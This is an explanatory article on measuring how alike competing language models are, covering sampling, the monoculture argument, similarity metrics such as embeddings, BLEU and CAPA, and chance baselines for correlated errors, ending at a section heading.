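# How Alike Are Competing Language Models in Their Answers and Values?

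## What would it mean for rival language models to be alike?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, trained on so much writing that it can answer questions, draft letters and produce code. Competing models include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek make Qwen and the DeepSeek models. People ask these models questions with a right answer, and also questions with many acceptable answers, such as what to call a shop or whether to take a job far from an ailing parent. Researchers call the second kind open-ended questions, and have begun to measure how much rival models differ in answering them.

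Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models from several of these companies to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The largest cluster of answers centred on "time is a river", and a smaller one on time as a weaver. English has plenty of other metaphors for time, such as a thief, a healer or money, but people are fond of the river too. How to interpret the agreement depends on how a model comes to give one answer rather than another.

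### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009, as if continuing a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

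Instruction tuning comes next. The developer keeps training the model to predict the next token, but only on example requests and their answers, so that it learns to respond as an assistant.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which people or automated judges compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic method, the developer uses those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. That makes it important for open-ended questions, where there is no answer key and the only guide is the judges' taste. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, mostly mathematics and code.

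Companies seldom publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models down to the individual data files. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which the team deliberately included instruction examples and worked reasoning, so pretraining and tuning are less separate than diagrams usually suggest. For the larger model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and tuning took about nine.

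Text written by other models, called synthetic data, is now common and can enter at nearly every one of these points. According to Lambert, models now write most of the answers used in instruction tuning, because they do it better at scale than most human writers. Preference data is more mixed, because the leading laboratories still prize human comparisons, even though each one costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while a model's judgments are consistent but biased. If several developers use the same model as a judge, they take on the same bias.

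Distillation means training one model to imitate another model's outputs. A company may do this with its own larger model. Lambert also reports that makers of openly downloadable models commonly train them on answers from closed commercial ones, so one company's model can directly influence a rival's. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the similarity between models comes from distillation and how much from shared web text or similar tuning, because the training details are mostly secret.

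### An answer is a draw from a distribution

A trained model can give different answers to the same question. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) contrasts this sampling, which sometimes picks a less likely token, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely one.

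The temperature setting, T, controls how often that happens. If z_v is the score of token v, then the probability of drawing v is

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. At T = 1, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, the formula leaves the learned distribution as it is. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding.

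In an invented example, only three words can follow "Time is a": river with a score of 2, thief with 1 and weaver with 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks river about 67% of the time, thief 24% and weaver 9%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises river to 87%, and doubling it to 2 lowers river to 51%. River stays the most likely word because temperature changes how much more likely the top word is than the others, but not which word is on top.

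The effect of temperature is less predictable for whole texts. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a toy model in which raising the temperature makes the complete outputs less varied. This can happen when an early token determines how many ways the text can continue, because more randomness at the start can send more of the outputs down a path with only one continuation.

Some recent models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and related sampling settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. Users who want more variety from such models have to ask for it in their prompts.

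Two identical models with the invented distribution above, each asked for one metaphor at T = 1, will give the same one only about 51% of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²). One answer from each company therefore shows very little about how alike their models are, and a fair comparison needs many answers from each.

### Four things that go by the name of similarity

Repetition within a model means that one model gives much the same answer each time someone asks it the same question. Similarity between models means that different models give much the same answer. Models can have either property without the other. If one model always answers "river" and another always answers "thief", both are completely repetitive but have nothing in common. If both spread their answers evenly over the same forty metaphors, neither repeats itself much, but they are as alike as two models can be. Repetition is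 a nuisance for someone who asks one assistant for ten ideas, while similarity matters to someone who tries a second company's model hoping for something else.

Two answers can be similar in wording or in meaning. "Time is a river" and "the hours run past like water under a bridge" express the same idea but share hardly any words, while "You should take the job" and "you should not take the job" give opposite advice in nearly the same words. A measure that counts shared phrases can therefore score the same pair of answers very differently from one that compares meanings.

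Similarity of values is a separate matter. "Values" here means the pattern in what a model recommends, or ranks higher, when two good things conflict, without any claim that the model has convictions. Two assistants might answer the question about the ailing parent in different styles, one with a numbered list and the other with a warm paragraph, and both favor staying home. Two others might use the same stock phrases about balance but favor opposite choices. Measuring overlap in metaphors therefore reveals nothing about similarity of values, and vice versa.

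None of these kinds of likeness is bad in itself. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that whether variation is welcome depends on the purpose of the task. In Dhingra's example, answers about managing severe chronic pain should all agree on drug interactions and dangerous doses but cover a broad range of treatments worth considering. A model can provide breadth by giving different answers on different occasions or by putting several views into one answer, and Dhingra notes that current models lean towards the second. A model that always returns the same balanced survey is highly repetitive but may still serve a user who wants to see the options. That seems a fair defence for some political questions. It is weaker for a request like "which should I choose?", where a survey delays the recommendation the person asked for.

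### Why rivals might differ, and why they might not

Commercial reasoning suggests that rival models should differ. The companies employ different people, answer to different governments and court different customers, some mainly businesses and others the general public. Some also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic trains Claude with a list of written principles that it calls a constitution. A model uses those principles to critique and revise answers and to choose the better of two. Tuning can also change a model substantially. Lambert mentions a small model from the Allen Institute whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the team changed only the tuning. This gain in ability doesn't show that values change as readily, but it does show that two products built on much the same foundation can end up performing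 very differently.

However, competing models are built from much the same materials. Every large developer draws on the same public web. Developers also buy human preference judgments from specialist vendors, and one vendor can serve several developers. Lambert lists as an open question whether the paid workers follow their instructions or their own values. He adds that outsiders have little means of checking whether a published specification matches what the workers were told. Companies can also converge without sharing anything. If most customers like polite, cautious, well-organised answers, firms competing for those customers will each train their models to give such answers.

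### The monoculture argument

The worry about many parties relying on one system predates current chatbots. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The analogy is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. The familiar fear is correlated failure, in which conditions change and the shared algorithm goes wrong for everyone at once.

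Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that harm can occur without any such shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluators, who make independent mistakes, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. Suppose the vendor ranks the candidates A, C, B, and one firm's evaluators would have put B first. If both firms buy the vendor's ranking, they hire A and C. If that firm uses its own evaluators instead, the two firms hire A and B.

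In several natural models of ranking, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list is on average better than the second choice on that same list. The firm that hires second therefore does better on average with its own independent ranking than with an equally accurate one the first firm has already used. If it is also true that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two hires together would be better on average if both firms kept their human evaluators.

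The loss arises only while the algorithm is better than people but still fallible, since a perfect algorithm would lead the firms to the two best candidates. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much overall welfare a related kind of hiring market can lose in this way, and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

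Sharing a system can also change who bears its errors, which matters apart from overall welfare. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the effect on applicants rather than employers. In an invented example, three employers each wrongly reject 10% of the people who apply. If their mistakes are independent, about one applicant in a thousand is wrongly rejected by all three. If they use the same screening system, a hundred in a thousand are. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference. The risk is greater for applicants when many employers use a flawed system than when only one does, because someone it rejects can normally try elsewhere, but under monoculture the other employers use it too. The paper measures this effect by dividing the observed rate of people who fail everywhere by the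 rate that independent failures would produce, which gives a ratio of 100 in the invented example.

They also widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that are similar because their makers built them from common parts, as rival language models are. Their tests of whether common parts lead to common failures gave mixed results. On three datasets, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people. Sharing a pretrained model did not always do so, and the method of adapting it mattered a lot. Training only a thin final layer produced more uniform outcomes than adjusting the whole model. These were small classifiers from before the chatbot era, so the numbers don't apply to current models, but the results are a reason not to assume models are alike just because they share components.

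The hiring model fits chatbots only partly, because it depends on competition for something scarce. Two people can use the same metaphor without harming each other, although two shops may mind having the same slogan. The applicant's predicament carries over better. Someone who doubts one assistant's advice can ask another, but the second opinion is useful only to the extent that the two models have different blind spots. Similarly, if one assistant neglects a moral or political outlook, users can still find it in a competitor that gives it weight, but switching doesn't help if all the assistants neglect it. However, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) warn in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a claim of too much agreement always depends on how much agreement the analyst expected.

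Choosing among companies gives users a choice among values only if rival models differ in what they recommend. The difference must also be larger than the variation in one model's answers when someone asks it the same question twice.

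## How is the similarity of two models' answers measured?

To compare two models, researchers collect many answers from each and usually measure how close any two answers are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Jiang and colleagues used this measure in the study that found many river metaphors in models' answers, and most later researchers either copy their procedure or dispute it.

### The standard method

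Jiang and colleagues extracted 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and chose 100 for the test, with people checking that each one was open-ended. Every model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers used a common setting, top-p 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

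Next, an embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts of similar meaning, mainly for search, where a question has to match a document that may share few of its words. To compare two lists u and v, multiply them number by number, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (√Σ u_i² × √Σ v_i²)

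The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose model A's two answers have the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4), and model B's one answer has the embedding (0, 1). The lengths are 5, 5 and 1. The cosine of A's two answers is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, which is the within-model similarity and measures repetition. The cosine with B's answer is 3/5 = 0.60 for A's first answer and 4/5 = 0.80 for its second, so the between-model similarity is their average, 0.70. An embedding of (0, 10) for B would give the same results, because dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction.

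With 50 answers from each model, the within-model average for each question covers 1,225 pairs and the between-model average covers 2,500. The researcher then averages over the questions. Many studies report distance instead, usually 1 minus the similarity, so A's 0.96 becomes 0.04.

An average such as 0.75 is hard to interpret by itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Answers to unrelated questions had a median cosine of about 0.11. Answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as calling time a river or a thief, still had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. Two answers that share a topic, a language and a chatbot style can therefore score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues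 draw attention to averages above 0.8, a threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute.

The average also doesn't show whether the answers fall into distinct groups. Suppose eight of ten answers use the river metaphor and two use other metaphors. If river pairs have a cosine of 0.85 and all other pairs 0.70, the average over the 45 pairs is 0.79. Ten mild rewordings of a single metaphor could have the same average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the averages in the original study are consistent with either case. They also cite earlier findings that a few coordinates can dominate the cosine in some embeddings, and that rescaling those coordinates brings the scores closer to human judgments of similarity.

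### Matching sentences and counting shared words

A whole-answer embedding represents an answer as one list of numbers, so a long answer with an extra section of warnings can have an embedding very close to that of a short answer without it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure called InfoMatch, which embeds each sentence separately. For every sentence in answer A, InfoMatch finds the highest cosine similarity with any sentence in answer B, then averages these values to get P. It does the same from B to A to get R. The score is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two when they differ.

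Suppose A gives two pieces of advice, and B gives the same two in slightly different words and adds a third. If the best matches for A's sentences score 0.9 and 0.8, P is their average, 0.85. If the best matches for B's sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, R is 0.70 and the overall score is 0.77. The extra advice lowers the score, but the order of the sentences doesn't affect it.

Word-overlap measures are older and simpler. BLEU, from machine translation research, checks how many of one text's runs of one to four words also occur in the other, and penalises a text that is too short. The result depends on which text goes first, so Qiu and colleagues average the two directions. ROUGE-L, from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. It doubles the length of that series and divides by the total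 number of words in both texts.

"Time is a river" and "time is a thief" share three words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is 6/8, or 0.75. "Time is a river" and "the hours run past like water under a bridge" share only "a", so they score 2/13, or 0.15. Two different ideas therefore score much higher than two versions of the same idea. The problem is less extreme with longer answers, but it doesn't go away. Dhingra describes research in which models wrote stories in different words but kept reusing the same plot elements.

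### Labelling ideas and counting them

A more direct method is to have a reader identify each answer's main idea. For a metaphor, that is whatever the writer compares the subject to. People can't read millions of answers, so researchers often use a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude worked only from the text of each answer, not from embeddings.

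The labels show what share of the answers each idea has, and the effective number condenses those shares into one figure. If p_i is the share of idea i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and the effective number is exp(H). It is 1 when every answer has the same idea, and k when k ideas are equally common.

If eight of ten answers use the river and the other two each use a different metaphor, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and the effective number is about 1.9. The pool contains three metaphors but has less variety than a pool of two equally common ones. Three equally common metaphors would give H = ln 3 and an effective number of 3.

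The effective number can also separate repetition within a model from similarity between models. A model that always answers "river" and one that always answers "thief" each have an effective number of 1, and pooling equal numbers of their answers gives 2. If two models give equally many, equally varied answers, pooling doubles the effective number when they share no ideas and leaves it unchanged when they have the same ideas in the same proportions.

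An effective number near two can mean two equally common ideas or, as with the 1.9 above, one dominant idea and a few rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also report the share of the most common idea. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers. However, 132 answers, most of them from five of the 15 models, listed several metaphors, and each metaphor received its own label. Counting every label gives an effective number of 6.23. Counting only the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor gives 1.86, with the river in 85.1% of them. Both figures are legitimate, because someone who receives a list does see alternatives, while someone who receives a single metaphor will usually get the river.

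The result also depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas. River, tide and ocean had separate labels here, and merging them would lower the effective number. Some answers have no obvious main idea, and in a wider test on twelve topics, the labelling model could not classify 20% of the answers to the plain prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against asking a language model to rate the similarity of answers directly, because model judges tend to favour text that resembles their own output. Labelling by a model may have some of the same bias.

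Embeddings and labels can give different results on whether variety has increased. In one test, Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the work of a poet known for startling images. The effective rank of the pooled answers, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread over, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and with twelve topics that increase could be due to chance. The models may have expressed the same ideas in new words. But the share of answers that the labeller could not classify roughly doubled under the reworded prompts, so the labels may have missed ideas that were harder to name.

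### Checking the measures against people

Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were and compared the ratings with their similarity measures. They chose 90 pairs from the data of Jiang and colleagues to cover a wide range of embedding similarity, and edited some to vary the formatting while keeping the content. Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the pairs from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical), with three people rating each pair. They first gave each pair one overall rating, and a day later rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, which included length, layout and writing style.

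In one pair from the data, both answers explained the term "linear graph", which in mathematics means a set of points joined in a line. One answer had headings, a list of properties and a section on applications. The other was a short explanation with an example, and it wrongly defined the graph as one where every point has two neighbours, which would make a loop. The embedding similarity was 0.852. The human raters gave the pair 3 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall.

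Meaning affected the raters' overall ratings more than form did, but form had an effect of its own. Qiu and colleagues used rank correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with overall ratings was 0.714 for meaning ratings with form held constant, and 0.326 for form ratings with meaning held constant.

| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning | Correlation with judged form |
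|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.260 |
| Whether both answers use lists | 0.161 | 0.590 |

The embedding correlated only moderately with judged meaning, and its correlation with form was too weak to distinguish from zero. On a larger set of 500 pairs, embedding similarity was almost unrelated to whether both answers used headings or were similar in length. Two other embedding models showed much the same pattern. Embeddings can capture form, though. StyleDistance, an embedding model trained to capture writing style, reached a correlation of 0.509 with form.

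Sentence matching's lead over whole-answer embedding is less certain than the two figures suggest, because the 95% confidence intervals for their correlations with meaning overlap (0.46 to 0.72 for sentence matching, 0.22 to 0.59 for the embedding). The raters also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.606 for form but only 0.329 for meaning. Individual raters were fairly consistent, giving exactly the same meaning rating in 19 of 24 cases when they saw a pair again. Much of the disagreement seems to come from people having different ideas of what it takes for two answers to mean the same thing, which limits how closely any automatic measure can follow their average rating.

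The ranking of the measures also varies with the type of text. *SEFORA* (2026) compares pieces of feedback on student essays. Word-overlap measures had correlations below 0.1 with human scores, and several embedding models stayed below 0.3. The highest correlation, 0.67, came from a larger OpenAI embedding model after the researchers added a phrase before each piece of feedback describing the type of text. They considered even that too low for reliable evaluation. Word overlap did better than the plain embedding on chatbot answers but far worse on feedback, so a measure that works for one task needs checking again before use on another. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has yet validated a measure for the questions and scale that researchers now use to support claims about homogeneity.

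### Twenty-five measures on one scale

Qiu and colleagues then calculated 25 measures for the answers of 18 models. Besides the four that compare content, these cover vocabulary, grammar, reading level, emotional tone, punctuation, the use of headings and lists, and whether an answer starts with a stock phrase such as "Sure!". Each model contributed at least 30 usable answers to each of 279 English questions from the collection of Jiang and colleagues. The team had first removed any instructions about style or format from the questions, so the results show how the models answer by default.

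Fifteen of the models belong to five families whose weights anyone can download: Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba, OLMo from the Allen Institute, GLM from Z.ai and Granite from IBM. The other three are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Nano. None is from Anthropic. All 18 are small or lightweight, because collecting dozens of answers to every question from larger commercial systems would have cost too much. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that those larger systems may behave differently, so the results can't show how alike the strongest assistants are.

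The raw results of the 25 measures have no common scale. A response length is in characters, a cosine has a maximum of 1, and two answers to the same question rarely have many four-word runs in common. Qiu and colleagues therefore express each result as a distance and compare it with two others:

N = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

The random distance is the average distance between the answers in 10,000 random pairs, drawn from all the questions and models. N is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random pair.

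For whole-answer embeddings, the random distance is 0.895, the between-model distance 0.176 and the within-model distance 0.101. N is therefore (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905. For BLEU the distances are 0.992, 0.939 and 0.837, so N is 0.053 / 0.155, or about 0.34. The table gives these and a few of the others.

| Measure | Within-model distance | Between-model distance | Random distance | N |
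|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The same answers can score 0.905 on embeddings and 0.34 on BLEU because embeddings capture topic and general content and BLEU counts matching phrases. A model's answers share topics and general content with its rivals' answers nearly as much as with each other. But about two-thirds of the phrase overlap its answers have beyond random pairs disappears when the second answer comes from another model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models express similar content in different words. The sentence-matching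 result supports them, since that measure was the closest to judged meaning and N is still 0.805. Neither a low BLEU score nor a high embedding score alone shows whether two answers express the same ideas. In a separate comparison of yearly releases, embeddings and sentence matching moved in opposite directions.

Some of the gap, though, comes from the random pairs. These are nearly always answers to different questions, so their embeddings are far apart because the topics differ. If the other two distances stay the same, a larger random distance moves N closer to 1. If the random distance were 0.30, which is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas in answer to the same question, N would be 0.124 / 0.199, or about 0.62. This is only an illustration, because the two teams used different embedding models, but it shows how much the 0.905 may depend on the choice of random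 pairs.

The opposite happens with stock openings, because whether an answer starts with "Sure!" depends mostly on the model and hardly at all on the question. Most random pairs come from two different models, so the random distance is almost certain to be close to the between-model distance, and N is near zero. Qiu and colleagues accept that the distance between random pairs is not a strict upper limit for such measures. They treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

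Those distances can support a different ranking when compared as a ratio. Answers from two models are 74% further apart than two answers from one model when measured by embeddings, but only 12% further apart when measured by BLEU. Embeddings therefore make the models look less alike than BLEU does by this ratio, although they make them look more alike by N. The ratio is also flawed, because BLEU distances between long answers are all close to the maximum of 1, which leaves little room for a large ratio.

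## How much agreement would independent models show?

If two models score 80% and 70% on a test of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, both will be right on 56% of the questions (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong on 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the models would agree on 62% of the questions by chance. With those scores, they could agree on at most 90%. Agreement of 64% would therefore be weak evidence that the models are alike, and 85% would be strong evidence.

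The 62% is a baseline, or null model, meaning the agreement to expect without any special convergence. Qiu and colleagues used a cruder baseline, random pairs of answers. When there is an answer key, we can calculate a better one from each model's accuracy. But other factors also make independent models agree, and the result can change a lot depending on which of them the calculation includes.

### Rival models often choose the same wrong answer

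Two models may agree because both know the answer, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that both models got wrong. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models, supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, supplied the answers of 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions.

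Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guessing would produce 12.7% agreement, and the average was 42.3%. Agreement exceeded the guessing rate for every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

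They then used a regression to find out which pairs' mistakes coincide most. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's rate on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. The rate also rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from different companies therefore tend to share more of their mistakes than two mediocre ones do.

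In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairings by hand and measured how far each model's ratings differed from the human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models make more similar errors as they improve. They also acknowledge a weakness in the guessing baseline, which treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen. A pupil who forgets to carry when multiplying 17 by 6 gets 62 instead of 102. If 62 is among the options, pupils who have never met will pick it far more often than the other wrong answers. Strong models may mainly miss questions that have an option like this. They would then choose the same wrong answer more often, even without having influenced each other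 or learned from the same material.

### A score with chance taken out

Looking only at shared mistakes ignores most of a good model's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses all of them in a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). CAPA starts from the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o) that two models put on each option o. For one question, the probability that the models would pick the same option is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all the options. Averaging this over all the questions gives the observed agreement, c_obs.

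Measuring agreement with probabilities instead of final answers avoids exaggerating small differences between models. If one model puts 49% on "yes" and the other 51%, their final answers are opposite although their probabilities are almost identical. Calculated from the probabilities, their agreement on that question is about 0.5 rather than 0.

The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

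where p̄ is the average probability that a model puts on the correct option and n is the number of options. The last factor appears because two models that are both wrong may choose different wrong options. The score is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

which is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models reach. It is 0 for independent models and can be at most 1. For models that are 80% and 70% accurate on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. If they agree on 70% of the questions, κ is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29.

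Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band. The average score rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one set and in most tasks of the other. An older measure that also corrects for accuracy rose as well. A measure of the distance between two models' probabilities that doesn't correct for chance showed no clear trend.

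### Hard questions make independent models agree

Neither study's baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others. Suppose half the questions in the yes-or-no test are easy and half are hard. One model gets 100% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, and the other gets 90% and 50%. Their overall scores are 80% and 70%, so chance agreement is still 62%.

On the easy questions the first model is always right, so the two agree whenever the second is right, which is 90% of the time. On the hard ones they are both right 30% of the time and both wrong 20%, so they agree 50% of the time. Across the whole test they agree 70% of the time, and the chance-adjusted score is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21, even though the models are independent on every question.

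Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to separate how able the candidates are from how hard the questions are. It gives the probability that model j gets item i right as

Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted this formula to all the answers and subtracted each predicted probability from what happened, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that had a 90% chance of being right but was wrong has a leftover of −0.9. If two models have large leftovers of the same sign on the same items, they agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

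They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. They used 72 models on HELM and 451 on a harder Hugging Face set of 11,994 questions. Excess agreement was widespread under the baseline of Kim and colleagues, the baseline of Goel and colleagues, and a version of the new formula that gave every item the same difficulty. Allowing difficulty to vary shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

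Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty explained the similarity and concluded that it didn't. They sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same similarity at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest. A constant score across levels doesn't rule out difficulty, though. In the invented test, the score is zero among the easy questions and zero among the hard ones, but 0.21 for the whole test. The check would count against difficulty if the score within narrow bands of difficulty, with chance agreement recalculated for each, stayed as high as the overall score.

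*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) dealt with the tempting wrong answers in another way. The study gave 38 newer models ten sets of test questions, with five attempts at each question. For every pair of models, it used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two mistaken models would pick the same option. Excess agreement remained, with an average κ between about 0.09 and 0.17 depending on how much structure the two models' writing had in common. However, the expected rate of both models being wrong was calculated from each model's overall error rate, as in 0.2 × 0.3, so some of the remaining excess could come from differences in question difficulty.

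### A uniform group of models hides its own uniformity

Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so Jo and colleagues' formula estimates difficulty from the models' answers. A question that most of the models miss counts as hard, which means the result depends on which models are in the group.

To see how much, they fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone. Those models probably have similar designs and training data, but their leftover correlations were little more than noise. The correlations among the OpenAI models rose when the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened in a more controlled test with 57 small programs that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests seemed unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of programs.

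If three near-copies of one model all miss the same question, a formula fitted only to those three treats the question as very hard and so predicts their shared failure. If the group also includes three unrelated models that answer it correctly, the shared failure becomes surprising again. Agreement is therefore hardest to detect when the whole group is alike. Jo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the fitted abilities and difficulties can shift while still giving nearly the same predictions. The bound is proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how varied the questions and models are in the direction where they vary least, so quadrupling h halves the bound.

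This leaves two explanations for the HELM result. The models may really be independent once difficulty is accounted for, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes make questions look difficult. Jo and colleagues could not tell which is right. The result was clearer for the larger, more varied Hugging Face group. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters seemed to follow developer and model family, and did not match strengths in particular subjects such as mathematics or reading. The researchers concluded that there is some real convergence among these models.

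Panels of AI judges raise the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the largest component of the judges' shared errors accounted for 29% of the total variation and had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of judges who got an item wrong. The paper interprets this component as item difficulty, but a blind spot shared by all the judges would produce the same pattern.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the usual formula for k judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), nine judges whose errors have an average correlation r of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Some items being harder than others could explain part of this overlap, but wrongly answering "contradiction" also made up 51% of the errors common to all nine, though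 it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items.

### How much should the baseline explain?

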